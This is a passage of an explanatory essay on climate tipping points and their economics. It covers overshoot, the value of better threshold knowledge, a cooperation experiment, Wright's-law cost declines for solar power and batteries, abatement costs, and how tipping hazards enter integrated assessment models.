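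If warming settles permanently at 2°C, an estimated four to seven systems will most likely tip. If it peaks at 2°C but spends only 100 years above 1.5°C, the number falls to two to four. At 3°C, 8 to 11 systems tip with permanent warming, compared with about four with a century-long overshoot. All the systems might avoid tipping if warming stayed below 2.5°C and exceeded 1.5°C for less than 30 years. Coral reefs and the subpolar gyre, a system of currents in the North Atlantic, leave the least time to bring temperatures back down. The Greenland ice sheet, despite its low threshold, does not tip until the overshoot has lasted more than 10,000 years.

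The model does not include one system setting off another, and Ritchie and colleagues note that some of the overshoots they simulate would be implausible even with carbon removal. Still, a calculation based only on peak warming would leave out much of the value of lowering temperatures afterwards. A 2026 review, as reported in The Ecologist's *Climate nears tipping points*, recommends keeping peak warming below 2°C, returning below 1.5°C as quickly as possible, and reaching about 1°C in the long term.

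The AMOC appears sensitive to the rate of warming, so two paths that end at the same temperature can carry different risks. Börner and Dijkstra use a simple illustrative model with a threshold at a forcing of 1. They raise the forcing to 0.7 and stop. The system adjusts when the rise takes a fifth of the simulated period, but when it takes a seventh, the system tips without ever reaching the threshold. If the AMOC works this way at the rates of warming now expected, early emission cuts are worth more than later cuts of the same size, even if both lead to the same final temperature.

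Averaging over possible thresholds works for emission cuts, because each tonne avoided helps wherever the true threshold lies, but it works much less well for adaptation. Milkoreit and Willcock give the example of northern Europe, which could go on getting warmer and wetter or could turn much colder and drier within decades. A city that designed its heating, drainage and water supply for the average of those two climates would not be prepared for either. Kopp and colleagues observe that several metres of sea-level rise is a far smaller problem for people who can adapt if it happens over many centuries rather than one or two. They add that some coastal planners already use high-end projections that include ice-sheet collapse, so planning need not wait for a precise threshold. Planners could still learn from better physics how soon they need to build.

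Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by injecting fine particles into the stratosphere. Kopp and colleagues see it as the only option for most tipping points besides faster emission cuts and engineering the ice itself, and they consider it potentially harmful. They accept that a precisely known threshold might justify it in an emergency, but argue that the actual thresholds are so uncertain that they give no reason to use it to keep warming strictly below a policy target. The evidence on thresholds cannot identify a particular temperature at which the emergency begins, but cooling would still lower the expected loss, and policymakers could weigh that benefit against the side effects.

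### What better knowledge is worth

The value of information is how much knowing something before a decision improves the expected result. Suppose the world must choose between a strict policy that stops warming at 2°C and a moderate one that stops it at 2.5°C. The strict policy costs 3 per cent of output more than the moderate one, after subtracting the ordinary damage it avoids. The threshold is equally likely to be at 2.2 or 3.5°C, and crossing it costs 10 per cent of output.

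Without further knowledge, the strict policy is better because it costs 3 per cent of output, while the moderate policy has an expected loss of 5 per cent. Suppose instead that scientists can locate the threshold before anyone has to choose. There is a 50 per cent chance that they find it at 2.2°C, in which case the world adopts the strict policy and loses 3 per cent. Otherwise they find it at 3.5°C, and the world adopts the moderate policy and loses nothing. The expected cost falls from 3 per cent to 1.5 per cent, so locating the threshold in advance is worth 1.5 per cent of output.

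The value of this information depends on how close the decision is. If the strict policy's net cost were 5 per cent, the two policies would tie and the information would be worth 2.5 per cent, the maximum in this example. If the ordinary damage avoided by the strict policy covered its cost, the world would choose it wherever the threshold lay, so the information would be worth nothing for this choice. It would also be worth nothing if the strict policy's net cost were more than 10 per cent. Research on thresholds is therefore more useful for expensive measures whose costs and expected benefits are close than for cheap ones that already pass the cost-benefit test.

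Real warnings are less reliable. If the scientists named the right threshold 80 per cent of the time, the information in the original example would be worth only 0.5 per cent of output. At 70 per cent it would be worth nothing, because a reassuring report would be too unreliable to make the moderate policy the better choice. Researchers look for statistical signs that a system is losing resilience and might be approaching a tipping point. However, *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* discusses ways a system can lose resilience without having a tipping point.

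In the example, waiting to learn the threshold before choosing a policy is better than acting now only if the delay less than doubles the cost of the strict policy, adding under 3 per cent of output. This assumes the delay doesn't push warming past 2.2°C. Funding the research while cutting emissions avoids the delay.

### When countries decide separately

The examples so far have a single decision maker who pays the whole cost of a policy and receives the whole benefit. In practice, each country pays for its own emissions cuts and shares the benefit with all the others. Knowledge of the threshold therefore has another use, which Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested in a laboratory in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*.

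Five hundred students at the University of Magdeburg played a game in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for emission cuts. A player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Each chip contributed earned every member of the group €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15, which came out of a separate fund if necessary. Players first proposed a group target and made a pledge, neither of which was binding, and then chose how much to contribute. In one version of the game, the threshold was 150 chips. In the other four, it was equally likely to be any number in a range centred on 150, and a computerised wheel picked it after the players had contributed.

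The prediction uses the same slope as before. If all the others give their full share, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and forgoes €0.05, a gain of €0.95. Holding it back also raises the chance of falling short, at an expected cost to that player of €15 divided by the width of the range. Self-interest therefore favours contributing only when

15/width ≥ 0.95,

or when the range is no wider than about 15.8 chips. For the group as a whole, contributing is worthwhile in every version. Even in the widest range, an extra expensive chip cuts the group's expected loss by €1.50 and returns €0.50 in payments, for a cost of €1.

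| Threshold, in chips | One player's expected loss from holding back a chip | Groups that avoided the €15 loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15, for certain | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None for certain; 1 had a 7% chance | 18% |

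Cooperation broke down between threshold ranges of 10 and 20 chips, as the model predicted. Players still gave some chips, although strictly self-interested players would have given none. With the widest range, most gave either nothing or the ten cheap chips. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, uncertainty about the size of the loss, rather than the location of the threshold, had no such effect.

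Students playing for a few euros are a rough stand-in for governments, which differ in wealth and exposure and negotiate repeatedly. The players also knew the odds exactly, while governments have no agreed odds for the AMOC. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) notes that the earlier experiments in general modelled uncertainty as a known probability. Groups do cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, according to a review of these experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

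A single decision maker has a steady reason to cut emissions even when the range of possible thresholds is wide. When ten players each count only their own share of the loss, the same range can leave them with too weak a reason to act. Better science could help by narrowing the range, but Barrett and Dannenberg warn that early-warning signals may narrow it too little or arrive too late. They recommend giving countries another reason to comply, as the Montreal Protocol did by using trade restrictions to help protect the ozone layer.

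## How cheap clean technology changes the cost side

A country pays for its own emissions cuts but shares the benefit with everyone else, so it is more likely to make a cut if it is cheap. If a clean technology costs less than the one it replaces, the country gains from switching even if it ignores the climate. Solar power is now the cheaper option in many places, and batteries are extending that advantage to the hours after dark.

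### Why solar power and batteries became cheap

Most energy technologies do not get steadily cheaper. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, found that coal, oil and gas cost about as much now, after inflation, as they did 140 years ago. Extraction methods improved, but companies used up the easiest deposits and moved on to harder ones. Nuclear power has become more expensive, and the cost of capturing and storing carbon dioxide has not fallen in fifty years of commercial use. Solar power, by contrast, costs less than a thousandth of what it did when companies first sold it in 1958.

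Solar panels are simple and identical, so factories can mass-produce them and improve the process as they go. *The momentum of the solar energy transition* (Nijsse, Mercure and colleagues, 2023) describes how the technology began in space and at remote sites, where it had few competitors. Subsidies, mainly in Germany, then created a much larger market, and Chinese manufacturers made the panels mainstream. Solar firms also borrowed techniques from the computer industry, and lenders charged them less as their projects came to look safer.

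Wright's law describes the pattern. Cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles:

cost = c₀ · (x/x₀)^(−b),

where x is the total produced so far, c₀ is the cost when that total was x₀, and b sets how steeply cost falls. After one doubling, cost is 2^(−b) times its earlier level. The learning rate, which is the percentage saved with each doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20 per cent, and five doublings cut cost to about 33 per cent of its starting level. Doublings get harder to achieve, though. Starting from 1 gigawatt (GW) of solar panels, the first five need another 31 GW and the next five need almost 1,000 GW.

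Nijsse and colleagues cite learning rates of about 20 per cent for solar and 10 per cent for onshore wind. Way and colleagues report that production of lithium-ion batteries grew by 30 per cent a year between 1995 and 2018 while costs fell by 12 per cent a year. If cumulative output grew as fast as yearly output, the learning rate for batteries was about 29 per cent.

Wright's law is a correlation. Experience does not lower costs by itself, but it tends to rise with research and investment, which do. Under a rival rule, a general form of Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each year regardless of output. The two rules are hard to tell apart while output grows steadily, and Way and colleagues report that they forecast about equally well. The difference matters for policy because buying solar panels today makes later ones cheaper under Wright's law, whereas under Moore's law a government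 could get the lower price by waiting.

### Costs and deployment in 2025

Analysts compare power sources by their levelised cost, the average cost of each unit of electricity over a plant's life, including construction and finance. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, written for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) by Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), gives world averages. The battery figure is the cost of installing a unit of storage capacity.

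| Technology | Cost in 2025 | Change since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | $44 per megawatt-hour (MWh) | −89% |
| Onshore wind | $33 per MWh | −71% |
| Offshore wind | $78 per MWh | −63% |
| Four-hour grid battery | $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage | −95% |

More than 90 per cent of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant. However, China lowers the average cost of renewable power. Outside China, solar averages $55 and onshore wind $51.

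Battery costs fell by almost 30 per cent in 2025. In very sunny regions, round-the-clock power from solar farms with storage now costs $54 to $82 per MWh, according to pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026). Power from new coal plants in China costs $70 to $85 per MWh, and power from new gas plants worldwide costs more than $100.

The cost of installing solar fell by about 6 per cent in 2025, close to what Wright's law predicts. Dardour and colleagues put new solar capacity at 511 GW, bringing the total to 2,392 GW. That is about a third of a doubling, so a 20 per cent learning rate implies a fall of roughly 7 per cent. The levelised cost of solar did not fall, because more expensive finance and slightly lower output per panel cancelled the gain.

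Estimates of new capacity vary (Ember, an energy think tank, counts 647 GW, according to TaiyangNews' *Ember*), so electricity output is a safer measure of progress. Solar output rose by 30 per cent in 2025 to 2,778 terawatt-hours (TWh), according to Ember's figures in Argus Media. That was about 9 per cent of world electricity demand. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) found that clean sources met all the growth in demand. Fossil-fuel generation fell by 0.2 per cent. Lempriere (2026), in *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’*, reports that Ember attributes this fall to a structural shift, whereas earlier falls followed economic crises or other one-off events.

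Electricity is only part of energy use. The International Energy Agency's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* reports that every major fuel expanded in 2025, although solar contributed the most to growth. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* (2026) reports that wind and solar grew fivefold over the past decade, but coal use also rose by 6 per cent, oil by 9 per cent and gas by 21 per cent.

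### Is the loop a tipping point?

As solar panels get cheaper, more people buy them, which lowers the price further. This feedback loop speeds up growth, but it creates a tipping point only if it becomes strong enough to continue without policy support.

Dardour and colleagues estimate how much the cost of installing solar falls as cumulative output grows, and how much sales rise in response. At their global learning rate of 34 per cent, 1 per cent more cumulative output lowers the cost of installation by about 0.6 per cent, which raises yearly sales by about 0.8 per cent. Because sales rise by less than the initial 1 per cent, a head start shrinks over time in percentage terms. The increase in sales is also below 1 per cent in every region they cover, from about 0.5 per cent in Europe to 0.93 per cent in Brazil, so on these averages the feedback boosts growth but doesn't cause it to run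 away.

Averages can hide a threshold, because buyers respond much more strongly when a technology becomes cheaper than its rival. In an invented example, a clean machine costs $100 once factories have made a million of them, its learning rate is 20 per cent, and the fossil-fuelled alternative costs $60. Nobody buys the clean machine without a subsidy until its price falls to $60, at a cumulative output of about 4.9 million. Covering the difference until then costs governments about $52 million. If they stop at 3 million machines, the price is still $70 and sales end. After 4.9 million, buyers no longer need the subsidy, and the next 15 million machines save them about $215 million as the price falls to $38.

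Real markets reach this point at different times because sunshine, fuel prices and interest rates vary. Nijsse and colleagues therefore simulated 70 regions and 24 power technologies. Investors in their model compare levelised costs, including storage, and are more likely to consider technologies that are already common. Each purchase lowers later costs, and the price of solar panels falls everywhere at once. The researchers tuned the model to match recent growth and added no new climate policies.

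In the main run, solar supplies 56 per cent of the world's electricity in 2050, and the fossil-fuel share falls from 62 per cent in 2020 to 21 per cent. When the researchers vary learning rates, fuel prices, borrowing costs and construction delays, solar supplies more than half of the electricity in 72 per cent of runs. Doubling the time needed to build a solar farm lowers solar's median share by 16 percentage points. They conclude that solar has probably passed a tipping point.

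Growth since then is consistent with their projection. If electricity demand keeps rising at its 2025 rate of 2.8 per cent a year, solar output needs to grow by about 11 per cent a year to reach a 56 per cent share in 2050. It grew almost three times as fast in 2025. But new technologies usually follow an S-curve, growing rapidly and then slowing as the market fills, and it is hard to tell from a few early years where the curve will flatten. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) identifies biases in the standard ways of estimating these curves, and also notes that energy forecasts have repeatedly underestimated the most important clean technologies.

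The "no new policies" assumption also keeps existing policies in place. The model includes Europe's carbon market, and because it is tuned to recent growth, it reflects the effect of other support. Some of that support has since gone. According to Dardour and colleagues, China replaced guaranteed solar prices with market-based ones in 2025, and the United States restricted its tax incentives. Growth over the next few years will be a better test of whether solar can sustain itself than the record set in 2025.

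How quickly people cut emissions may depend on more than price. *Social dynamics can delay or prevent climate tipping points* (Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch, 2025) models a population in which people copy one another's decisions about cutting emissions. The speed of copying had much more effect on whether the climate tipped than the net cost of the cuts. The model is simple and exploratory, so this is weak evidence about real buyers.

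The case for a tipping point is good for solar panels in sunny markets with expensive fuel, weaker for solar power worldwide, and weakest for the energy system as a whole.

### What a fast transition might save

Way and colleagues estimated the cost of replacing most of the energy system. They used a version of Wright's law that adds random shocks to each year's change in cost, so it produces a range of forecasts. To test it, they drew on earlier work in which researchers made about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, using only the data available at various past dates. The errors were about as large as expected under the method.

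They then compared three scenarios that supply the same energy services. The Fast Transition phases out fossil fuels by around 2050 and the Slow Transition by around 2070, while fossil fuels continue to dominate in the No Transition scenario. For each scenario, they simulated many possible paths for technology costs and fuel prices and added up the discounted spending to 2070.

The Fast Transition was cheaper than No Transition in about 80 per cent of cases. Its expected saving was about $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4 per cent and $5 trillion at 5 per cent. The discount rate affects only the size of the saving. In 2050, electricity networks cost $140 billion a year more under the Fast Transition than under No Transition, but the total cost is still lower, at about $5.9 trillion compared with $6.3 trillion. The Slow Transition saves less because the world keeps buying large amounts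 of fossil fuel for decades.

These savings depend on the world following the scenario. Way and colleagues chose the growth rates and forecast only the resulting costs. The table compares the rates at the start of two scenarios with growth in 2025. The wind figure is a rough inference from Argus Media's figures and Carbon Brief's figure of 18 per cent growth for wind and solar combined.

| Yearly growth in output | Fast Transition | No Transition | Actual, 2025 |
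|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 28% | 12% | 30% |
| Wind | 15% | 8% | About 8% |

Solar is keeping up with the fast scenario, but wind grew at the rate expected with no transition. In the fast scenario, coal use also stops growing almost immediately, which has not happened. The forecast may still be right about costs, but the world is not yet on the path that would produce the large savings.

### Measures that cost less than nothing

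A measure that saves money has a negative abatement cost, so it passes the cost-benefit test at any social cost of carbon, including zero, as long as cutting emissions does no net harm. Justifying it therefore doesn't require an estimate of the damage from tipping points such as the loss of an ice sheet.

Whether a project qualifies depends on what it replaces. The table uses costs from Dardour and colleagues and pv magazine, and an assumed emission rate of 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh for a new gas plant.

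| New clean plant | Its cost per MWh | Cost of new gas power per MWh | Abatement cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind, Germany | $52 | About $100 | −$120 |
| Solar, Germany | $65 | About $100 | −$88 |
| Round-the-clock solar, sunny site, upper estimate | $82 | About $100 | −$45 |
| Onshore wind, United States | $40 | $53 | −$33 |
| Solar, United States | $62 | $53 | $23 |

American solar has a positive abatement cost because gas is cheap there and solar farms are expensive to build. It would still pass a cost-benefit test at most of the social costs of carbon discussed earlier. The rows without storage somewhat understate the cost of wind and solar, because a gas plant can run on a still night when they cannot.

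Abatement costs can fall much faster than technology costs, because they depend on the price gap between the clean technology and the one it replaces. If the clean machine in the invented example costs $40 extra and avoids 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the abatement cost is $200 a tonne. One doubling of output cuts the machine's price by 20 per cent, from $100 to $80, which halves both the gap and the abatement cost. If the social cost of carbon is $100 a tonne without tipping points, buying the machine now breaks even, whereas before the price cut it would have done so only if tipping points doubled that value.

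### Would it have happened anyway?

A policy's benefit is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If solar is the cheapest option, companies might build it without any help, and the emissions avoided would not be a benefit of the policy. If a government subsidises 100 solar farms and companies would have built 80 of them anyway, the subsidy avoids only the emissions cut by the other 20. Each tonne it avoids therefore costs the treasury five times as much as it appears to when all 100 farms are counted.

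Nijsse and colleagues' own result supports the objection, at least for new subsidies for ordinary solar panels. If solar can come to dominate without further policy, paying people to buy panels achieves little. The researchers accept this and suggest that the carbon price needed to make renewables competitive may soon be zero. They recommend policies aimed at the remaining obstacles, such as weak grids and scarce finance.

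Earlier subsidies should be judged differently, because they may be the reason panels are cheap. Germany's feed-in tariffs, the usual example, guaranteed the owners of solar panels a fixed price for the electricity they supplied to the grid. Germany is not very sunny, and even now its solar power costs $65 per MWh, compared with $35 in India. The early tariffs were an expensive way to cut carbon if only the emissions avoided in Germany are counted. The stronger argument for them is that they helped create the market in which manufacturers learned to make panels cheaply, which then benefited buyers everywhere.

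The invented example shows why countries might provide too little of this support. Suppose one country pays the whole $52 million subsidy and later buys a tenth of the 15 million cheaper machines. It gets back about $21 million, less than it spent, while the world as a whole makes a net gain of about $163 million. Before discounting, the subsidy is worthwhile for the world even if nobody values the avoided emissions.

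Germany's contribution to the fall in solar costs is harder to determine. Nijsse and colleagues attribute a wave of investment and falling costs to feed-in tariffs, but they don't estimate how much of the fall the tariffs caused. Under Wright's law alone, early purchases have surprisingly little lasting effect on costs. Suppose a country bought a third of the first 100 GW of solar panels. At a 20 per cent learning rate, costs at the 100 GW mark would have been about 14 per cent higher without its purchases. Now that the world has 2,392 GW, subtracting the same purchases would raise costs by only about 0.4 per cent.

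The lasting benefit therefore depends on how far early purchases brought later ones forward. If another country would have made those early purchases five years later, Germany can claim credit only for five years of faster progress. If nobody else would have paid to get past the expensive stage, Germany can claim far more.

If costs fall with time alone, as under Moore's law, they would have fallen just as far without the subsidies. Way and colleagues consider the evidence strong that investment drives innovation in energy, although their forecasting tests cannot settle the question. When they repeated their analysis with Moore's law, the fast scenario was still cheaper. The argument for using cheap technology quickly therefore holds in either case, but the argument for subsidising it while it is expensive holds only if deployment itself lowers costs.

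#### Models that miss the learning

A model with fixed technology costs can make worthwhile early action look unjustified. In the example, it would keep the clean machine's price at $100 and put the extra cost of the subsidised machines at about $156 million, three times the real figure. It would also leave out the later savings. If each machine avoided one tonne of emissions and the social cost of carbon were $30 a tonne, even the first machine would look unjustified, because its extra cost of $40 would exceed the $30 benefit.

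If a model instead assumes that costs fall automatically with time, its optimal policy would be to wait for clean technology to get cheaper. But if Wright's law is right, costs fall as more of the technology is produced, so waiting to buy it would delay the fall in costs.

Many integrated assessment models include learning, but their builders limit it. They cap how fast a technology can spread or set a floor below which its cost cannot fall, partly to stop the model from switching to solar implausibly quickly. Way and colleagues found that real solar costs had repeatedly fallen below these floors. They also examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 per cent a year, or about 23 per cent over the decade. Costs actually fell by 15 per cent a year, or about 80 per cent in total.

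Such a model probably overestimates the cost of climate policy wherever solar provides much of the emissions cuts. This error makes policy look worse, as leaving out tipping damage usually does, but correcting one error does not correct the other.

### Where low costs run out

**Grids.** Wind and solar can supply most of a country's electricity fairly easily, but supplying the rest is difficult. Way and colleagues cite a study of 39 years of weather in 42 countries, which found that the right mix of the two could meet 72 to 91 per cent of demand without storage or surplus capacity. Twelve hours of storage raised this to about 90 per cent in most countries. Batteries are poorly suited to covering several dark, windless weeks, so the fast scenario includes enough stored fuel, made with clean electricity, to replace a month of wind and solar power. The round-the-clock solar costs above assume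 95 per cent reliability, so another source of electricity has to cover the rest.

**Falling revenue.** Solar farms in the same region all produce most around midday, which pushes down the price when they have the most to sell. Suppose solar power costs $44 per MWh to produce and electricity sells for $60 on average. If solar farms receive only 70 per cent of that average, they earn $42, and developers stop building them even though solar is the cheapest source. Dardour and colleagues report a growing number of hours with zero or negative prices in Europe and Australia. Developers are responding by adding batteries to sell power later in the day. About a quarter of the large-scale solar capacity that opened in 2025 has them.

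**Finance.** Nearly all of a solar farm's cost comes at the start, so the cost of its electricity depends heavily on interest rates. According to Dardour and colleagues, the cost of capital after inflation ranges from about 3 per cent in the United States and Australia to more than 10 per cent in the riskiest economies. At the world average installation cost and output, and with a life of 30 years, building and financing the farm adds about $24 to each MWh at 3 per cent and $50 at 10 per cent. Policy can increase adoption by lowering financing costs. Dardour and colleagues cite research in which well-designed long-term contracts lowered the cost of electricity by 30 to 40 per cent through better financing alone.

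**Existing fossil-fuel plants.** A new solar farm has to recover its full cost, while the owner of an existing gas plant has already paid for it and will keep running it as long as the price of electricity covers fuel and maintenance. If fuel and maintenance cost $35 per MWh, replacing the plant's output with solar power at $44 adds about $23 in costs per tonne of CO2 avoided. Large energy plants last 25 to 50 years, so only 2 to 4 per cent need replacing in a typical year. But Dardour and colleagues report that new wind farms with batteries already cost less than running existing coal and gas plants in several major economies, including China and Germany.

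**Cement, aviation and farming.** Cheap electricity does less to cut emissions that don't come from power stations. Making cement releases carbon dioxide from limestone as well as from fuel, so clean heat removes only some of the emissions. Capturing the rest requires technology that has no record of falling costs. Long-distance aircraft need fuels that store more energy per kilogram than batteries can. Producers can make such fuels from hydrogen. Electricity accounts for about 60 per cent of the cost of making hydrogen from water, so halving the price of electricity would cut that cost by about 30 per cent. Farming releases methane from cattle and nitrous oxide from fertiliser, which solar panels don't prevent. Way and colleagues leave farming and changes in land use out of their cost estimate, although their fast scenario would meet the 1.5°C target only if the world also controlled emissions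 from both.

Costs may also fall more slowly from now on. Solar panel prices dropped by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, but Dardour and colleagues attribute this mainly to a glut of Chinese factories selling at close to cost. Investment in clean-technology manufacturing has since fallen by about half. Dardour and colleagues still expect the cost of installing solar to fall from $667 per kilowatt in 2025 to $351 in 2035, a drop of 47 per cent over ten years, compared with 88 per cent over the previous fifteen.

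### What cheap technology cannot measure

Cheap clean technology lowers the cost of avoiding damage from tipping points, but its price gives no information about how large that damage would be. If the price of solar panels halved tomorrow, the AMOC would be just as likely to shut down at 2.5°C of warming, and a shutdown would do just as much harm.

When Way and colleagues add avoided climate damages to their energy savings, the benefit of the Fast Transition at a 5 per cent discount rate ranges from $31 trillion to $255 trillion, depending on whether the social cost of carbon starts at $30 or $300 a tonne. Better data on solar costs would do almost nothing to reduce this uncertainty. Replacing an expensive gas plant with a wind farm is worthwhile at any social cost of carbon in that range, but whether a cement works should capture its emissions at $200 a tonne depends on how much damage each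 tonne does.

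## How a tipping point enters an economic model

An economist can make a first estimate of the tipping damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide with three numbers:

extra cost per tonne = warming per tonne × rise in the probability of tipping per degree × present value of the loss.

A trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by about 0.45°C. Suppose each degree of warming raises the probability of an AMOC shutdown by 10 percentage points, and a shutdown would cost $50 trillion in present value. The trillion tonnes then raise the probability by 4.5 percentage points and the expected loss by $2.25 trillion, or $2.25 a tonne. If a shutdown would cost $500 trillion, the expected loss is $22.50 a tonne.

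These losses are easier to judge as shares of output. Suppose world output is $85 trillion and grows by 2 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 3.7 per cent. A permanent loss of 1 per cent of output, starting now, then has a present value of $50 trillion, and a 10 per cent loss has one of $500 trillion.

The first two numbers come from physics, though the second is much less precise. The AMOC range used earlier, 1.4 to 8.0°C, gives about 15 percentage points per degree instead of 10, which raises the $22.50 to about $34. The third number also depends on economics. Climate scientists can estimate how far and how quickly Europe would cool, but economists have to value the cooling and choose a discount rate.

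The calculation leaves out when the system tips, how fast the damage builds up and what people do afterwards, and each can greatly change the answer.

### Slow losses and the discount rate

The table keeps the 10 per cent loss of output and the 10 percentage points per degree, but varies the discount rate and how long the loss takes to build up. The loss grows at a steady pace once the system has tipped.

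| Time for the loss to build up | Cost per tonne at a 3.7% discount rate | Cost per tonne at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $22.50 | $77 |
| 50 years | $15 | $68 |
| 1,000 years | $1.40 | $16 |

A thousand years is at the short end of estimates for how long the Greenland ice sheet would take to melt. At a discount rate of 3.7 per cent, spreading the loss over that period cuts its cost by 94 per cent. The lower discount rate multiplies the cost of the sudden loss by 3.4 and that of the slow loss by about 11. A finding that ice sheets matter little to the economics may therefore depend more on the discount rate than on how the ice behaves.

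Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, in *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction*, gave each of five tipping points its own transition time. When they let Greenland's transition time vary within the model, the social cost of carbon barely changed, because the damage tends to be "discounted away anyway". Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, reports that Nordhaus also found a small contribution from Greenland, using a deterministic model of the melting ice.

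Wiskich (2024), in *Social Costs of Methane and Carbon Dioxide in a Tipping Climate*, derives a formula that includes the delay between tipping and the full economic loss. In the paper's example, tipping leads to a loss of 10 per cent of output, which starts fifty years after the system tips and takes another fifty to reach its full size. When losses are measured as shares of income and discounted at 1.5 per cent a year, the delay reduces the cost to a third of that of an immediate loss, leaving tipping damage of $22 a tonne.

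### A chance of tipping every year

Cai gives a common form for a hazard rate that rises with warming:

h(T) = 1 − e^(−λ · max(0, T − T₀)),

where T is the warming so far, T₀ is the warming below which the system cannot tip, and λ sets how steeply the risk rises. If T₀ is 1°C and λ is 0.0025, roughly the values in Wiskich's example, the chance of tipping is 0.25 per cent a year at 2°C and 0.5 per cent at 3°C. Over a century, these add up to 22 and 39 per cent.

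The modeller then imagines a planner who chooses the world's emissions and investment to make total discounted welfare as high as possible. Let V₀ be the welfare the planner can achieve from some date onwards if the system has not tipped, and V₁ the welfare if it has. The equation that links them is

V₀(this year) = u + β · [(1 − h) · V₀(next year) + h · V₁(next year)],

where u is this year's welfare and β is the weight on next year's. The modeller solves it backwards. After the system tips there is no way back, so V₁ depends only on the changed world and on how well the planner adapts to it. Once V₁ is known, the modeller can calculate V₀. The cost of tipping is V₀ − V₁, so it comes out of the model, whereas the three-number calculation had to assume it.

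### Two ways that emissions matter

Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, put a tipping point of this kind into DICE. An earlier version, Lemoine and Traeger's *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (2012), separates two effects of emissions that a model without tipping points leaves out. In simplified notation, with everything in today's money, the harm done by a tonne is

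d₀ + h · (d₁ − d₀) + Δh · (V₀ − V₁).

Here d₀ is the future harm from the tonne if the system has not tipped by next year, d₁ is the harm if it has, and Δh is how much the tonne raises next year's chance of tipping. Without tipping points, only d₀ remains. Lemoine and Traeger call the second term the differential welfare impact, because the same tonne may do more harm after the system has tipped. They call the third term, which is the harm from making tipping more likely, the marginal hazard effect.

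Suppose a tonne of emissions does $50 of harm if the system has not tipped and $80 if it has. At 3°C, the hazard rate above is 0.5 per cent, so the differential welfare impact is 0.5 per cent of the $30 difference, or 15 cents. If tipping costs $500 trillion, the marginal hazard effect is about 56 cents.

Both are small because they cover only one year. The warming from the tonne lasts for centuries and adds to the risk in every later year, and d₀ includes those later costs. If the yearly 56 cents grows with the economy at 2 per cent, the discount rate is 3.7 per cent, and each year there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the system tips and the cost stops, the total is about $26 a tonne. This is close to the $22.50 from the simple calculation, because a hazard that rises by 0.25 percentage points per degree adds up to about 10 points over forty years.

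Lemoine and Traeger found the same order of importance in their full model. Most of the increase in the carbon tax came from the risk in future years, and the next largest part came from the current year's marginal hazard effect. The current year's differential welfare impact was too small to see on their graph.

#### The slope of the hazard matters more than its level

*Climate Tipping and Economic Growth* (van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw, 2013) uses a simple growth model in which tipping permanently lowers the economy's productivity by 20 per cent. If the hazard rate is constant, cutting emissions cannot reduce the chance of tipping, so with no gradual climate damage the best carbon price is zero. The planner prepares for tipping by saving more. This leaves the economy with about 20 per cent more capital in the long run and slightly increases fossil fuel use. Li and colleagues compare this kind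 of risk to an asteroid strike that people cannot prevent.

The result changes when the chance of tipping rises with the amount of carbon in the air. In one version, the chance rises linearly from 2.5 per cent a year to 6.7 per cent when the carbon doubles, and the long-run carbon price is $22 a tonne. If the chance passes through the same two points but rises more steeply as carbon builds up, the price is $57. These annual chances are far higher than those in most climate models, so the pattern is more useful than the dollar figures.

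A high hazard can lower the carbon price. Avoiding emissions reduces the chance of a future collapse only if the collapse hasn't already happened, so the hazard rate works like an addition to the discount rate. In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model with gradual damage, halving the steepening hazard at every level of carbon raised the price slightly, from $71 to $73.

If only one tipping event is possible, a hotter future makes the event more likely to happen anyway, which lowers the benefit of cutting a tonne of emissions today. Wiskich calls this an "inevitability" effect. Allowing only one event instead of several lowers the tipping damage per tonne by 7 per cent on a low-warming path and by 13 per cent on a warmer one. An analyst who assumes that future climate policy will be weak could therefore calculate a smaller benefit from acting now. This calculation is correct for a single tonne,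 but it is a poor guide to a policy large enough to change the warming path.

### What happens after the system tips

Models also differ in what they change when the system tips. The simplest design removes a fixed share of output. Another raises the climate sensitivity, so later emissions warm the planet more. The table gives van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's long-run carbon prices for both designs, with the steepening hazard and gradual damage included. Without a tipping point, the price is $15.40.

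| Dollars per tonne | Productivity falls by 20% | Climate sensitivity rises from 3 to 4°C |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual damage before tipping | 5.70 | 4.10 |
| Gradual damage after tipping | 13.70 | 20.20 |
| Higher chance of tipping | 51.90 | 2.20 |
| Carbon price before tipping | 71.20 | 26.50 |
| Carbon price after tipping | 11.00 | 26.70 |

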